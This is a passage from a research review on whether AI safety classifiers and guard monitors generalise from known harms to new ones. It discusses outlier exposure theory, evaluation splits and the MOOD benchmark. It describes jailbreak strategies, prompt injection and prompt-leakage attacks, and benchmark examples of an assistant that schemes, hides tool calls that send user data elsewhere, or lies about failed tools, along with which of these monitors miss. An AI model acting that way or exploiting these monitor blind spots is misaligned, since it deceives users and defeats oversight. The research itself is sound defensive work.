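A bound based on distance gives more support to transfer. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance W to measure how far the real outliers lie from the training outliers. W is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If 90% of real outliers coincide with the training outliers and the other 10% lie at a distance of 5 from them, W is 0.5.

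Write $R_{\text{in}}$ for the loss on normal data, $R_{\text{aux}}$ for the loss on training outliers, and R for the loss in use, which combines normal data with real outliers. As in the original outlier exposure loss, λ is the weight on outliers. A model $\hat w$ trained on n normal examples and m outliers satisfies, with high probability and under some technical assumptions,

$$R(\hat w)\le \min_w\big[R_{\text{in}}(w)+\lambda R_{\text{aux}}(w)\big]+\lambda L\,W(D_{\text{real}},D_{\text{aux}})+O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big)$$

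The constant L limits how fast the outlier loss can change as an input moves. If L and W are both small, a model that handles the training outliers well must also handle the real ones fairly well, including kinds it has never seen. Collecting more outliers of the same kinds shrinks only the last term, not W.

Wang and colleagues then changed the training objective, so that the model learns from the worst distribution within a radius ρ of the training outliers:

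$$\min_w\Big[\hat R_{\text{in}}(w)+\lambda\sup_{D:\,W(D,\hat D_{\text{aux}})\le\rho}\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\,\ell(w;x)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is the outlier loss, and the hats mark quantities estimated from the training examples. In the new bound, the distance term becomes $\lambda L\max\{W-\rho,0\}$, which is zero once ρ reaches the distance to the real outliers. But the first term is higher, because the model has to do well on every distribution within the radius. If ρ is too large, these distributions include inputs that look normal, and the model can't both answer and reject them. In the image experiments, a very large radius combined with large steps could make training fail.

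The method shifts the network's internal feature vector for each training outlier, in ten small steps, in the direction that most increases the loss. It penalises the sum of the absolute changes to the vector's coordinates. Two inputs are therefore "near" if the network already represents them similarly. The radius limits the average shift, so a few outliers may move a long way if the others stay close.

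On CIFAR-100, this method had an average FPR95 of 29.7%, compared with 43.1% for ordinary outlier exposure. For language models, a paraphrase of a known scam might well lie within the radius, but a new kind of harm might not, and a harmless question on the same subject as a training outlier might be closer to that outlier than either. The guarantee is therefore useful for safety only if the features already place harmful requests closer to each other than to harmless ones.

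### Guarantees from unlabelled test inputs

Guarantees are also possible without training outliers if the learner uses inputs from deployment. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) consider a learner that receives n labelled training examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs from a possibly different distribution Q. A wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, and abstaining incurs a fixed loss of α. In a safety setting, the labels would be "safe" and "harmful", and abstaining might mean sending the prompt to a human reviewer.

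The learner first fits a classifier h to the training labels. It then considers the set V of all classifiers, within a known class, that agree with every training label. Any of them could be the true rule. The learner chooses a probability $a_i$ of abstaining on each test input $x_i$ so as to limit the damage in the worst case:

$$\min_{a\in[0,1]^n}\ \max_{g\in V}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[a_i\,\alpha+(1-a_i)\,\big|g(x_i)-h(x_i)\big|\Big]$$

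Suppose "mentions a dangerous chemical" and "asks how to hurt someone" both fit all the training labels. The two rules disagree on a question about storing bleach safely, which is a reason to abstain, but they agree on a cake recipe, so the system can answer. Abstaining at every disagreement would be too cautious, because some rule in V may disagree with h on almost any single input. The formula instead measures how much total damage any one rule could do across the whole batch.

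The expected cost per test input is at most

$$\alpha\,\lVert P-Q\rVert_{\text{TV}}+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

where the total variation distance $\lVert P-Q\rVert_{\text{TV}}$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns the class of classifiers can fit. If training covers 90% of the test distribution and lacks the other 10% entirely, the distance is 0.1. With α at 0.2, the first term is 0.02, which is what it would cost to know exactly where the gap lay and abstain there. A related result covers attackers who replace test inputs at will. The cost is then α times the share they replace, plus a small sampling term.

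Unlike the guarantees for outlier exposure, this one does not require the system to recognise new harm. It bounds the combined loss from errors and abstentions, and if every test input is new, the bound is no better than the loss from abstaining on everything. The method also assumes that the true rule belongs to the known class and is the same in training and in use. For a large neural network, d would make the second term exceed 1 at any realistic n. Kalai and Kanade's approach is probably more useful as an argument for giving a guard its recent traffic, which a deployed service already has, than as a procedure to run on a language model.

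### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most outlier detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Some measure whether the model is unsure which normal label to give, and others measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or dog, because its training didn't require features that distinguish animals from aeroplanes.

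In one text example, a language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal pairs, four uncertainty scores accepted about 95% of pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset. The question-answering pairs are the clearer failure, because the caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data and the model should arguably answer them.

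According to Li and colleagues, the results of training on outliers depend on which outliers the developer chose, so the method does not remove the problem. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of the same ten classes that came from other sources or had added noise and blur. The model had learned to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of inputs, including some that it should have classified. A chatbot with the same fault might refuse harmless requests in an unfamiliar dialect.

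An abstention class did no better in their test. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the abstention class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

The best reply starts from Li and colleagues' concession that an extra class is the most natural remedy, provided that its examples share some common structure and represent the outliers that will occur. An ideal abstention class does estimate whether an input is an outlier, but only for outliers like those in training, so the remaining dispute is about how well the training outliers cover those that will occur. Two object classes also provide very little coverage compared with the 30 outlier classes at which Hendrycks and colleagues saw the benefit level off.

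Safety filters have a further advantage because harmful requests share at least one property, whereas "anything else" in the image experiments has no common structure. If a language model already represents that property, a guard could learn it from some kinds of harm and recognise it in others. A guard also only has to detect whether a prompt is harmful, not whether it comes from a new distribution. This argument seems right in principle, but it assumes that training teaches the guard the shared property, which the theorems don't establish.

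The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss. Yao and colleagues found that outlier exposure barely changed accuracy on ordinary test images, from 94.4% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.1% to 74.3% on CIFAR-100, but the objection concerns shifted inputs. A separate guard would leave the chatbot's abilities intact, but it could still block valid requests that look unusual. The obvious remedy is to add unusual harmless inputs to the normal data, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili.

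### What a designer assumes

Someone who trains a guard on known harms and expects it to catch new ones is relying on five assumptions:

1. The training outliers cover the kinds of harm that will occur, or kinds that the model represents in a similar way. Otherwise c is low in the recall formula, and the bounds allow the guard to miss everything outside its training.
2. The feature that separates the two training sets is harm itself. If the harmful examples are all short and blunt and the safe ones are long and polite, a detector of short prompts fits the training data perfectly. It belongs to the set $\mathcal H^*_{\text{aux}}$ alongside a detector of harm, and the training labels alone can't tell them apart.
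3. The training data covers the forms and languages in which requests will arrive, such as Swahili, computer code or role-play. It needs both harmful and harmless examples in each. If all the role-play in the training data is harmful, the guard may learn to block role-play.
4. The harm is visible in the input. When a parent and a poisoner type the same question, the normal and harmful distributions overlap and β cannot be zero. More outliers don't help, although information about the user or the earlier conversation might.
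5. Future harm resembles past harm. The bounds for outlier exposure compare the training data with one fixed distribution of test inputs, whereas attackers look for whatever the guard misses. Kalai and Kanade's method can adjust to new inputs, but it too assumes that the rule for what counts as harmful stays the same.

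## How can transfer to unseen harm be tested?

To test transfer, researchers need harmful inputs of a kind that the model's training data lacks. These are hard to find for released models, because developers have already trained those models on large safety datasets that cover most published kinds of harm. Feng and colleagues note that a researcher would first have to discover several new types of failure. Developers would then probably add these to the training data of their next models, so the test would no longer measure transfer.

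One way to test transfer is to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten released guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's differed by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts also differ in style, since many present a harmful request as research or business, and far fewer of them are harmless (7%, against roughly 40% of the public prompts). A guard that let every prompt through would therefore score roughly 40% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones without memorising anything.

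Researchers can instead control the training data by training their own classifier, leaving something out on purpose and testing on what they left out.

### Why random splits mislead

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the data, train on most of it and test on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. This shows whether the classifier has done more than memorise individual prompts, but the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

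Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared cross-validation with testing on datasets left out of training, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Just under half of the prompts were malicious, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails that a model processes for its user. The classifiers were linear probes on the activations of released language models. For Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, but testing each dataset with a probe trained without it gave 0.912. These scores correspond to the probe ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs under cross-validation, and about 88 under the stricter test.

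Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. (The two scores printed for the model with the largest gap imply 16.9.)

Official test sets have the same weakness. Six of the datasets come with one, and the Llama probe scored 0.997 on them. Developers of guard models often include such a test. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, describes a guard trained on the WildGuardTrain dataset, and one of its five prompt tests is WildGuardTest. The other four come from different sources, so they are better evidence of transfer.

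A classifier can do well on a familiar dataset by recognising the dataset. Six of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe that recognises an email from the Enron archive can label it harmless without detecting anything about harm. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Even on five datasets that each contain both kinds of prompt, cross-validation overstated accuracy by 12.5 points on average.

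### Leaving out a dataset, a category or an attack type

Fomin's stricter test is leave-one-dataset-out testing. With datasets $D_1,\dots,D_K$, the researcher trains a classifier $f_{-i}$ on every dataset except $D_i$, tests it on $D_i$, and repeats this for each $i$. This measures the effect of a new source, but each source has its own format, authors and topics, so a drop in performance doesn't show whether unfamiliar harm or unfamiliar formatting caused it. The harm may not even be new, since two datasets can contain nearly the same requests.

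Some details of Fomin's test make it too easy, and others may exaggerate the gap. About a tenth of the prompts are exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless, so holding out one dataset can leave copies of its prompts in the training data. Fomin expects the gap to widen if the duplicates are removed. The probes also use activations from safety-trained models, so they may rely on features shaped by harms absent from the probes' own training data.

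A dataset with only malicious prompts has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores of all the held-out datasets, each scored by a different probe. If one probe gives consistently higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when both rank prompts well. The best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, so such shifts probably account for part of the gap. They would still cause errors in deployment, because nobody can know the right threshold for a source that hasn't appeared yet.

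Leave-one-category-out testing removes every dataset in a category from training. For plain harmful requests, Fomin's probe had an accuracy of 71.1% when one dataset was removed and 44.6% when the whole category was removed. The category consists of two similar datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, so when only one is removed, the probe still trains on the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, removing the category lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point more than removing a single dataset.

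This is a better test of novelty, but Fomin's categories are forms of attack, so the jailbreaks that remain in training may be for the same content as the plain requests that were removed. The test doesn't show whether a classifier trained on requests about fraud would recognise one about weapons.

In leave-one-attack-type-out testing, the researcher removes one jailbreak strategy from the training data and keeps the sources the same. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, did this with five strategies, including role play and appeals to ethics. They fine-tuned BERT, a small, older language model, on the other strategies and tested it on the removed one. It caught 92% to 100% of the jailbreaks that used the removed strategy, compared with 98% when the data were split at random.

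These figures look much better than Fomin's, but the test is easier in at least two ways. First, three of the five strategies belong to one family, in which the user claims special privileges or tells the model to act as if it had no restrictions. When Hawkins and colleagues held out one of these three, the other two stayed in training, and the classifier caught between 96% and 100% of the held-out jailbreaks. It did worst on appeals to ethics, which they consider the most distinct strategy. Second, nearly all the jailbreaks came from the same collection as the ordinary prompts, so any feature that separated the two there still worked at test time.

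The researchers labelled some jailbreaks by strategy and used classifiers with just over 80% accuracy to label the rest, so some examples of the "unseen" strategy may also have remained in the training data under another label.

### A training set with deliberate gaps

Feng and colleagues' benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), specifies the training data as well as the tests. Researchers may build a monitor only from a pretrained model and two training sets, one with 533,620 examples of ordinary instruction following and one with 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. To make the labelled set, Feng and colleagues took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations, and told a language model to answer them with a chosen level of harmful intent. A second model then judged how harmful each answer was.

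The training data excludes seven kinds of failure, and each has its own test set. Four involve unusual prompts:

- jailbreaks;
- requests for code that the assistant answers with insecure code;
- conversations in which the assistant pretends that a failed or nonexistent software function worked;
- conversations in which the assistant calls a function and hides this from the user.

In the other three, the prompts are familiar and only the assistant's final response is unusual. The assistant flatters the user extravagantly, steers them into harmful choices ("controlling"), or secretly plans harm ("scheming"). Researchers can therefore compare a monitor's performance on unfamiliar prompts with its performance on unfamiliar behaviour. However, most of the tests involve a misbehaving assistant, and only the 583 jailbreaks directly test a monitor on harmful requests of a new form.

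The researchers set the threshold using 2,160 safe conversations like those in training and don't adjust it on the held-out failures. At a 1% false positive rate, only about 22 of the safe conversations lie above the threshold, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.6% and 1.5%. This uncertainty matters when two monitors differ by only a few points. MOOD also includes the 500 harmless Swahili conversations.

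To check that the failures were missing from training, Feng and colleagues gave a language model a description of each failure and asked it to find matches in samples of the data. At least 92.8% of the conversations in each test set matched that set's description. In the training data, the share was usually below 1%, but it was 2.9% and 4.0% for jailbreaks in the two training sets, and 7.8% for controlling behaviour in the labelled set.

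Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the judging model, and give examples. Still, 7.8% of the labelled set would be about 6,600 conversations. If only a tenth of the matches were real, the guard would have been trained on more than 600 examples of a supposedly new failure. In Liznerski and colleagues' image experiments, a few hundred outliers made a large difference. The guard models also did best on controlling behaviour, so that result is weak evidence of transfer.

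A more basic weakness is that the pretrained models have read much of the internet, including discussions of jailbreaks, insecure code and scheming AI. Feng and colleagues concede this, but they argue that a guard learns which behaviour counts as unsafe from its later training, and point out that their guards often missed the held-out failures. Earlier exposure should make a failure easier to recognise, so it can't explain those misses. But when a guard does catch a held-out failure, it may have generalised from the labelled conversations or used something it learned in pretraining.

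This distinction may not matter much to a developer, since real guards also start from pretrained models, but it does matter for predicting how a guard will handle a harm that nobody has written about.

MOOD can also be used to test whether training on a variety of failures helps in itself. Adding jailbreaks to the training data might improve recall on another failure simply because the two are similar. Feng and colleagues therefore trained separate guards, each with one of the six failures other than the one being tested added to its training data, and counted the share of conversations that at least one guard flagged. They compared this "union" with a single guard trained on all six. If the single guard catches more, the combination helped in a way that similarity between pairs of failures doesn't explain.

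The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard. Each of the six separate guards is allowed to flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they can flag up to 6%, while the single guard is allowed to flag only 1%. A win for the single guard is therefore convincing, but a tie is hard to interpret.

### Starting from models without refusals

For chatbots, researchers can remove the effects of earlier safety training instead of building a guard from scratch. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with "abliterated" versions of three released models, whose refusals other developers had removed. They trained these models on about 7,400 pairs of safe and unsafe responses to prefer the safe one in each pair. Before this training, the models gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of the test prompts, which left plenty of room to measure improvement.

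Removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove everything a model learned from safety training. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, cite work that found a direction for harm in a model's activations even after abliteration had removed its refusals. Such a model may still represent requests as harmful but no longer connect that representation to refusing. New training on a few kinds of harm could restore the connection for every kind, which would look like transfer from the new examples. MOOD avoids this problem by starting from pretrained models without safety training.

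Kumar and colleagues also used a classifier two-sample test to check that their test prompts differed from their training prompts. They embedded each prompt with a sentence encoder, trained a logistic regression to distinguish test prompts from training prompts, and measured its AUROC on held-out prompts. If the two sets came from the same distribution, the AUROC would be about 0.5. It was 0.503 for two halves of the training data, 0.964 for HEx-PHI, 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.998 for AdvBench. A second encoder gave similar results.

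These figures show that the prompts come from different distributions, but not that the harms are new. If someone rewrote every training prompt as a formal letter, the test would probably separate the letters from the originals almost perfectly, even though the requests were the same. Safety datasets are easy to tell apart, which is why this test gives such high scores and why Fomin's probes could exploit their training sources.

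Kumar and colleagues sorted the prompts by type of harm. Types that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the test prompts. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. But every type in the test data also appears in the training data, which includes about 150 examples of malware and cyberattacks. The experiment therefore tests transfer to rare harms and new wording, which is a weaker form of generalisation than transfer to unseen harms.

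### Harmless inputs and fair comparisons

Every test of transfer needs harmless inputs as well as harmful ones, because a model that abstains on everything would have perfect recall even on new kinds of harm. One prompt-injection detector in Fomin's comparison came close to this, catching 99.8% of harmful requests but also flagging 82.4% of harmless prompts. The choice of harmless inputs affects what the test can measure.

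Safe prompts from the training distribution show whether the model still does its normal job. Unfamiliar harmless inputs, such as the Swahili conversations, show whether it rejects anything unfamiliar. Kumar and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, to test whether their models had learned to refuse prompts just because they contain alarming words.

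Researchers can also rewrite harmful prompts to remove only the harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes a test that changes "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", keeping the length and grammar the same. The probes' accuracy on such prompts fell as low as 8.0%, which suggests they still classified most of the harmless versions as malicious.

A harder test pairs a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, so that neither the subject nor the form of the request shows which is harmful. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) uses 450 manually reviewed pairs of this kind. It keeps the trained probe and its threshold fixed, and reports cases in which a probe that ranked its source data well did much worse on the pairs.

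A probe can score each harmful request above the harmless request it is paired with and still be of little use as a filter. Suppose it gives the harmful and harmless requests scores of 0.9 and 0.7 in one pair, and 0.6 and 0.4 in another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 0.6 also flags the harmless one at 0.7. A test of transfer should therefore report errors at a single threshold for all requests, as well as the share of pairs ranked correctly.

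Paired examples can also test whether a guard detects a particular harm or only danger in general. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard that answers questions about one category of harm at a time. In its evaluation, the guard gets the same question about two texts, one from the category in question and one from a neighbouring category. The evaluation categories have different names and boundaries from those in training, so memorising the training labels is not enough. But they cover similar areas of harm, so the evaluation tests transfer to new definitions more than to new harms.

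Two monitors are comparable only if they have the same false-alarm rate, because any monitor can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall. Mishra and colleagues compared probes with the monitored model's own refusals by setting each probe's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. At this false-alarm rate, probes that read the model's activations just before it replied caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%.

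The probe's gain over the model's own refusals also needs checking. Suppose the model refuses 32 of 100 harmful prompts and the probe flags 44. If the probe flags 28 of the 32 refused prompts, it misses 4 that the model refused and catches 16 that the model answered, for a net gain of 12. That gain shrinks if the model actually refused some of those 16. Mishra and colleagues found that their automatic search for refusal phrases had missed some refusals and cautious replies and counted them as answers, so part of the gain they measured came from these errors.

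They also trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of words and word pairs, using the same examples as the probes. On reworded prompts, it ranked harm better than the original version of Latent Guard, a published probe method, in all 15 models they tested. A baseline like this takes little compute, and without one it's easy to conclude that a probe is using the model's understanding of harm when vocabulary alone would have given equally good results.

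### Opponents who adapt

All the tests so far use a fixed set of prompts. Fomin stresses that holding out datasets measures a fixed shift, and that a classifier with a small gap may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. Suppose a guard catches 95% of phrasings of a new harmful request. If a user tries ten phrasings and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

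Kumar and colleagues added several attacks to their tests. One adds a string of characters that the researchers optimised against the original release of the model, so the string isn't adapted to anything the new training changed. Three others search for a weakness in each newly trained model. In one of these, PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request up to ten times in response to the target's refusals. The researchers tried these three attacks on only 40 harmful requests, compared with 398 for the optimised strings. For one of the three, they ran a single short search per request, so they treat its success rate as a lower bound on what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

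## Do safety classifiers trained on known harms recognise new ones?

Safety classifiers recognise some new harms, mostly those that resemble harms in their training data. In the most controlled test, a guard model caught 91% of unsafe conversations of a familiar kind and an average of 31% across seven kinds absent from its training data. Its detection rate for individual unseen kinds ranged from zero to 83%. Other researchers report classifiers that catch well over 90% of unseen attacks, but what they held out usually closely resembled something in the training data.

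### Ten harmful examples

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic seem to have been the first to use outlier exposure directly on harmful prompts, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had two collections of conversations between paid workers and language models. In the helpfulness collection, the workers asked for help with ordinary tasks, and in the red-team collection, the workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour, for example by asking for help robbing a bank.

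The researchers began with a detector that learned only from helpful prompts. It compared a language model's activations x for a prompt with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations for helpful prompts:

$$\text{score}(x)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)-(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The first term is a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. The subtracted term uses only the variance of each feature, so the score is high when a prompt combines features in an unusual way. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A prompt one unit above average on both features gets a score of about 1.1 − 2 = −0.9. A prompt one unit above average on one feature and one unit below on the other gets 20 − 2 = 18. With a 52-billion-parameter model, this detector reached an AUROC of about 0.85.

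Bai and colleagues then trained one linear layer on the language model's activations to separate helpful prompts from a handful of harmful red-team prompts, leaving the model itself unchanged. To balance the two classes, they repeated the harmful prompts. With 10,000 helpful prompts and ten harmful ones, each harmful prompt would appear 1,000 times. The layer's output for the harmful class served as the detector's score. This is the abstention class with all the normal labels merged into one, and Bai and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Thulasidasan as their sources.

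Ten harmful examples raised the AUROC of the large model to 0.94. With ten examples, a model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86, slightly better than a model 4,000 times its size with none.

These results show that a classifier can recognise new examples of harm, but they are weak evidence that it can recognise new kinds. The researchers drew the ten examples at random from the training part of the red-team collection, according to the appendix, and tested on other prompts from the same collection. Ten prompts are unlikely to cover every kind of harm that the workers tried, so some transfer between kinds probably took place. However, the paper doesn't break the results down by kind, and the classifier may have learned features that red-team conversations share. Each prompt in this collection is a dialogue up to the person's latest message, and at each step the workers had picked the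 more harmful of two replies. If the classifier read whole dialogues, it could also use the model's earlier bad replies as a clue.

If the scores of helpful and harmful prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 would mean catching about 45% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean catching about 19%.

### Seven kinds of failure missing from training

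Anthropic's conversations later became the HH-RLHF dataset, which supplied the prompts for Feng and colleagues' benchmark, MOOD. The guards in MOOD closely resemble the original method, but unlike Bai and colleagues' training data, theirs leaves out the kinds of failure used in the test.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations that each guard caught at a 1% false positive rate. The guards were built on two families of pretrained models, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and the column headings give model size in billions of parameters.

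| Kind of failure | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 86.6 | 90.8 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.6 |
| Controlling replies | 72.0 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 60.8 | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 35.8 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 40.6 | 44.8 | 55.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 27.4 | 46.3 | 49.5 | 12.4 | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Scheming | 14.4 | 37.1 | 42.0 | 35.8 | 19.1 | 24.8 |
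| Hidden use of tools | 0.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lies about failed or missing tools | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of the seven unseen kinds | 21.4 | 31.3 | 32.9 | 21.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |

Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard, but that figure includes familiar kinds of harm. Its average on the seven unseen kinds is 31.3%.

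This is real transfer, because a guard that had learned nothing relevant would catch about 1% of each kind. Training on known harms also seems to have helped beyond ordinary instruction following. For comparison, Feng and colleagues gave written principles to models trained only to follow instructions and asked them to rate how well each conversation complied. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model caught 13.6% of the unseen failures. The comparison is rather unfair, though. With the other five models, the rating method caught nothing, even for familiar harm, because it rated some safe conversations very badly, which forced the threshold to an extreme.

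A looser threshold would not fix the guard's poor detection. When Feng and colleagues allowed 2% false positives instead of 1%, the average detection rate, including familiar harms, rose only from 38.8% to 44.1%.

### Why some failures carried over

The controlling replies look much like the harm in the training data, which is roughly bad advice in answer to everyday questions. In one example, a user asks how to return an item without a receipt, and the assistant recommends lying and making a scene. The training data may even contain some controlling replies, according to the benchmark's own audit.

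Part of the difficulty with sycophancy is deciding what counts as unsafe. In one test conversation, the assistant effusively praises a user for asking whether spark plugs need calibrating. Feng and colleagues had labelled the training conversations by how harmful the replies were, and a guard could not learn from those labels that such praise should be classed as harmful. Missing this conversation is a different sort of error from missing another in the test set, in which the assistant congratulates a self-declared murderer.

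The 46.3% result for jailbreaks is probably the most relevant to chatbot filters, though some of the misses may be defensible. In the paper's example, a user asks in code how to sabotage an airliner's navigation, and the reply only lists the parts of a navigation system. A guard that judged the reply on its content could reasonably let it through.

The scheming result is more surprising. The same guard missed 63% of these conversations, even though they include private reasoning in which the assistant states its harmful plan outright. Each conversation also contains a sympathetic and sensible-looking reply to the user, which may have lowered the score.

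The three kinds with results near zero also have polite and competent visible text. In one example, an assistant reports that it has created a playlist when the tool returned an error. In another, an assistant correctly answers a question about prime numbers while emailing the user's data elsewhere. A guard has to compare the assistant's words with its actions to detect the harm. Detecting insecure code also requires technical knowledge, since a vulnerable program looks much like a secure one.

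The guards seem to have misclassified these kinds of harm as safe with high confidence. None of the 1,998 conversations with insecure code scored as high as the most suspicious 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Feng and colleagues suggest that a guard that has only seen successful tool calls labelled safe learns to treat tool calls in general as safe. The guards may also have learned to treat code in general as safe.

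A plot of the activations of the largest Qwen guard supports this account. Familiar conversations lie roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Controlling and sycophantic conversations also lie along it, but conversations about tools and code lie well away from it. Suppose the guard scores a conversation by its position along this line, with typical safe conversations at 0 and unsafe ones at 10. A conversation with insecure code could lie 15 units to the side of the line but still be at 0 along it, so the guard would score it the same as a typical safe conversation even though it is unlike anything in training. This is the old theoretical objection to the abstention class, that its weight vector points in only one direction.

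### Ensembles and larger models

If one guard is confidently wrong, several guards might at least disagree. Feng and colleagues trained ensembles of five and used the highest of the five scores:

$$S(x)=\max_{i=1,\dots,5} S_i(x)$$

The idea resembles Kalai and Kanade's method of abstaining where rules that fit the training data disagree. It can work very well in principle. If five guards each caught 30% of unseen failures independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, but they would catch only 30% if they all caught the same failures.

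The real ensembles were close to the second case. The Gemma ensemble at 9 billion parameters caught 29.5% of the unseen failures on average, slightly fewer than the single guard. The Qwen ensemble at 7 billion caught 25.8%, slightly more than its single guard's 24.0%. Feng and colleagues found that the members' scores were highly correlated. All the members were trained on the same conversations, with the same gaps, so ordinary training may keep finding similar detectors even if many different ones would fit the data.

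Larger guards did better on unseen failures. From the smallest to the largest, the average score rose by 11.5 points with Gemma and 7 points with Qwen. Most of the Gemma gain came between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for every size, and they suspect that the largest Gemma model needed different ones.

Larger guards improved mainly on the kinds of harm that smaller ones already caught some of the time. Recall on jailbreaks rose from 12.4% to 32.0% as the Qwen guards grew, perhaps because larger models are better at understanding disguised requests. Recall on insecure code stayed at zero at every size, and the smallest Qwen guard caught more scheming than the two larger ones. The pretrained models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so guards built on newer models would probably do better overall. But using a model twenty times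 larger did not help with the kinds of harm that the guards had missed entirely, which suggests that those failures come from what the guards learned from their training data and not from a lack of ability.

### Held-out attacks from the same family

The results look much better when researchers hold out one type of attack and keep the others. Hawkins and colleagues removed every role-play prompt from their classifier's training data, and it still caught 96% of them. Role play accounts for about 40% of the jailbreaks they labelled by hand.

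Shared vocabulary may explain much of this. In a test on familiar strategies, a classifier that used only word frequencies caught 95.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.3% for the fine-tuned BERT model. Hawkins and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts often mention OpenAI, ethics or guidelines, because they ask the model to set aside its developer's rules. A new strategy that mentions the same rules is easy to recognise. They didn't test the word-frequency classifier on held-out strategies, so it is unknown how much shared vocabulary helps. Their weakest result, for appeals to ethics, is also the least certain, since they had only ten hand-labelled examples.

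In narrower fields, transfer can be almost perfect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) studies attempts to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The researchers held out each of four families of attack in turn, and their detector caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks with no false positives. The families produce their prompts in different ways but share an aim, so a detector that recognises the aim does not need to recognise the method. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as those in training. Each test had about 1,000 of them, so a false positive rate of up to about 0.3% could have gone unnoticed.

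*BASIS* (2026) describes a stricter version of this test for prompt injections. The researchers trained probes on a single type of attack and tested them on five others, rather than leaving out just one type. In every case, the probes ranked every attack above every harmless input. This is impressive given how little variety the training data had, but all six types hide an instruction inside other material, and one just combines several techniques.

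The probes' probabilities were less reliable than their rankings. Log-loss on unseen types was typically between 0.15 and 0.27, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 76% to 86%. A probe trained on a mixture of all six types gave the best-calibrated probabilities. Training on varied outliers can therefore make it easier to choose a threshold, even when the ranking cannot improve.

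### Unseen topics and unseen goals

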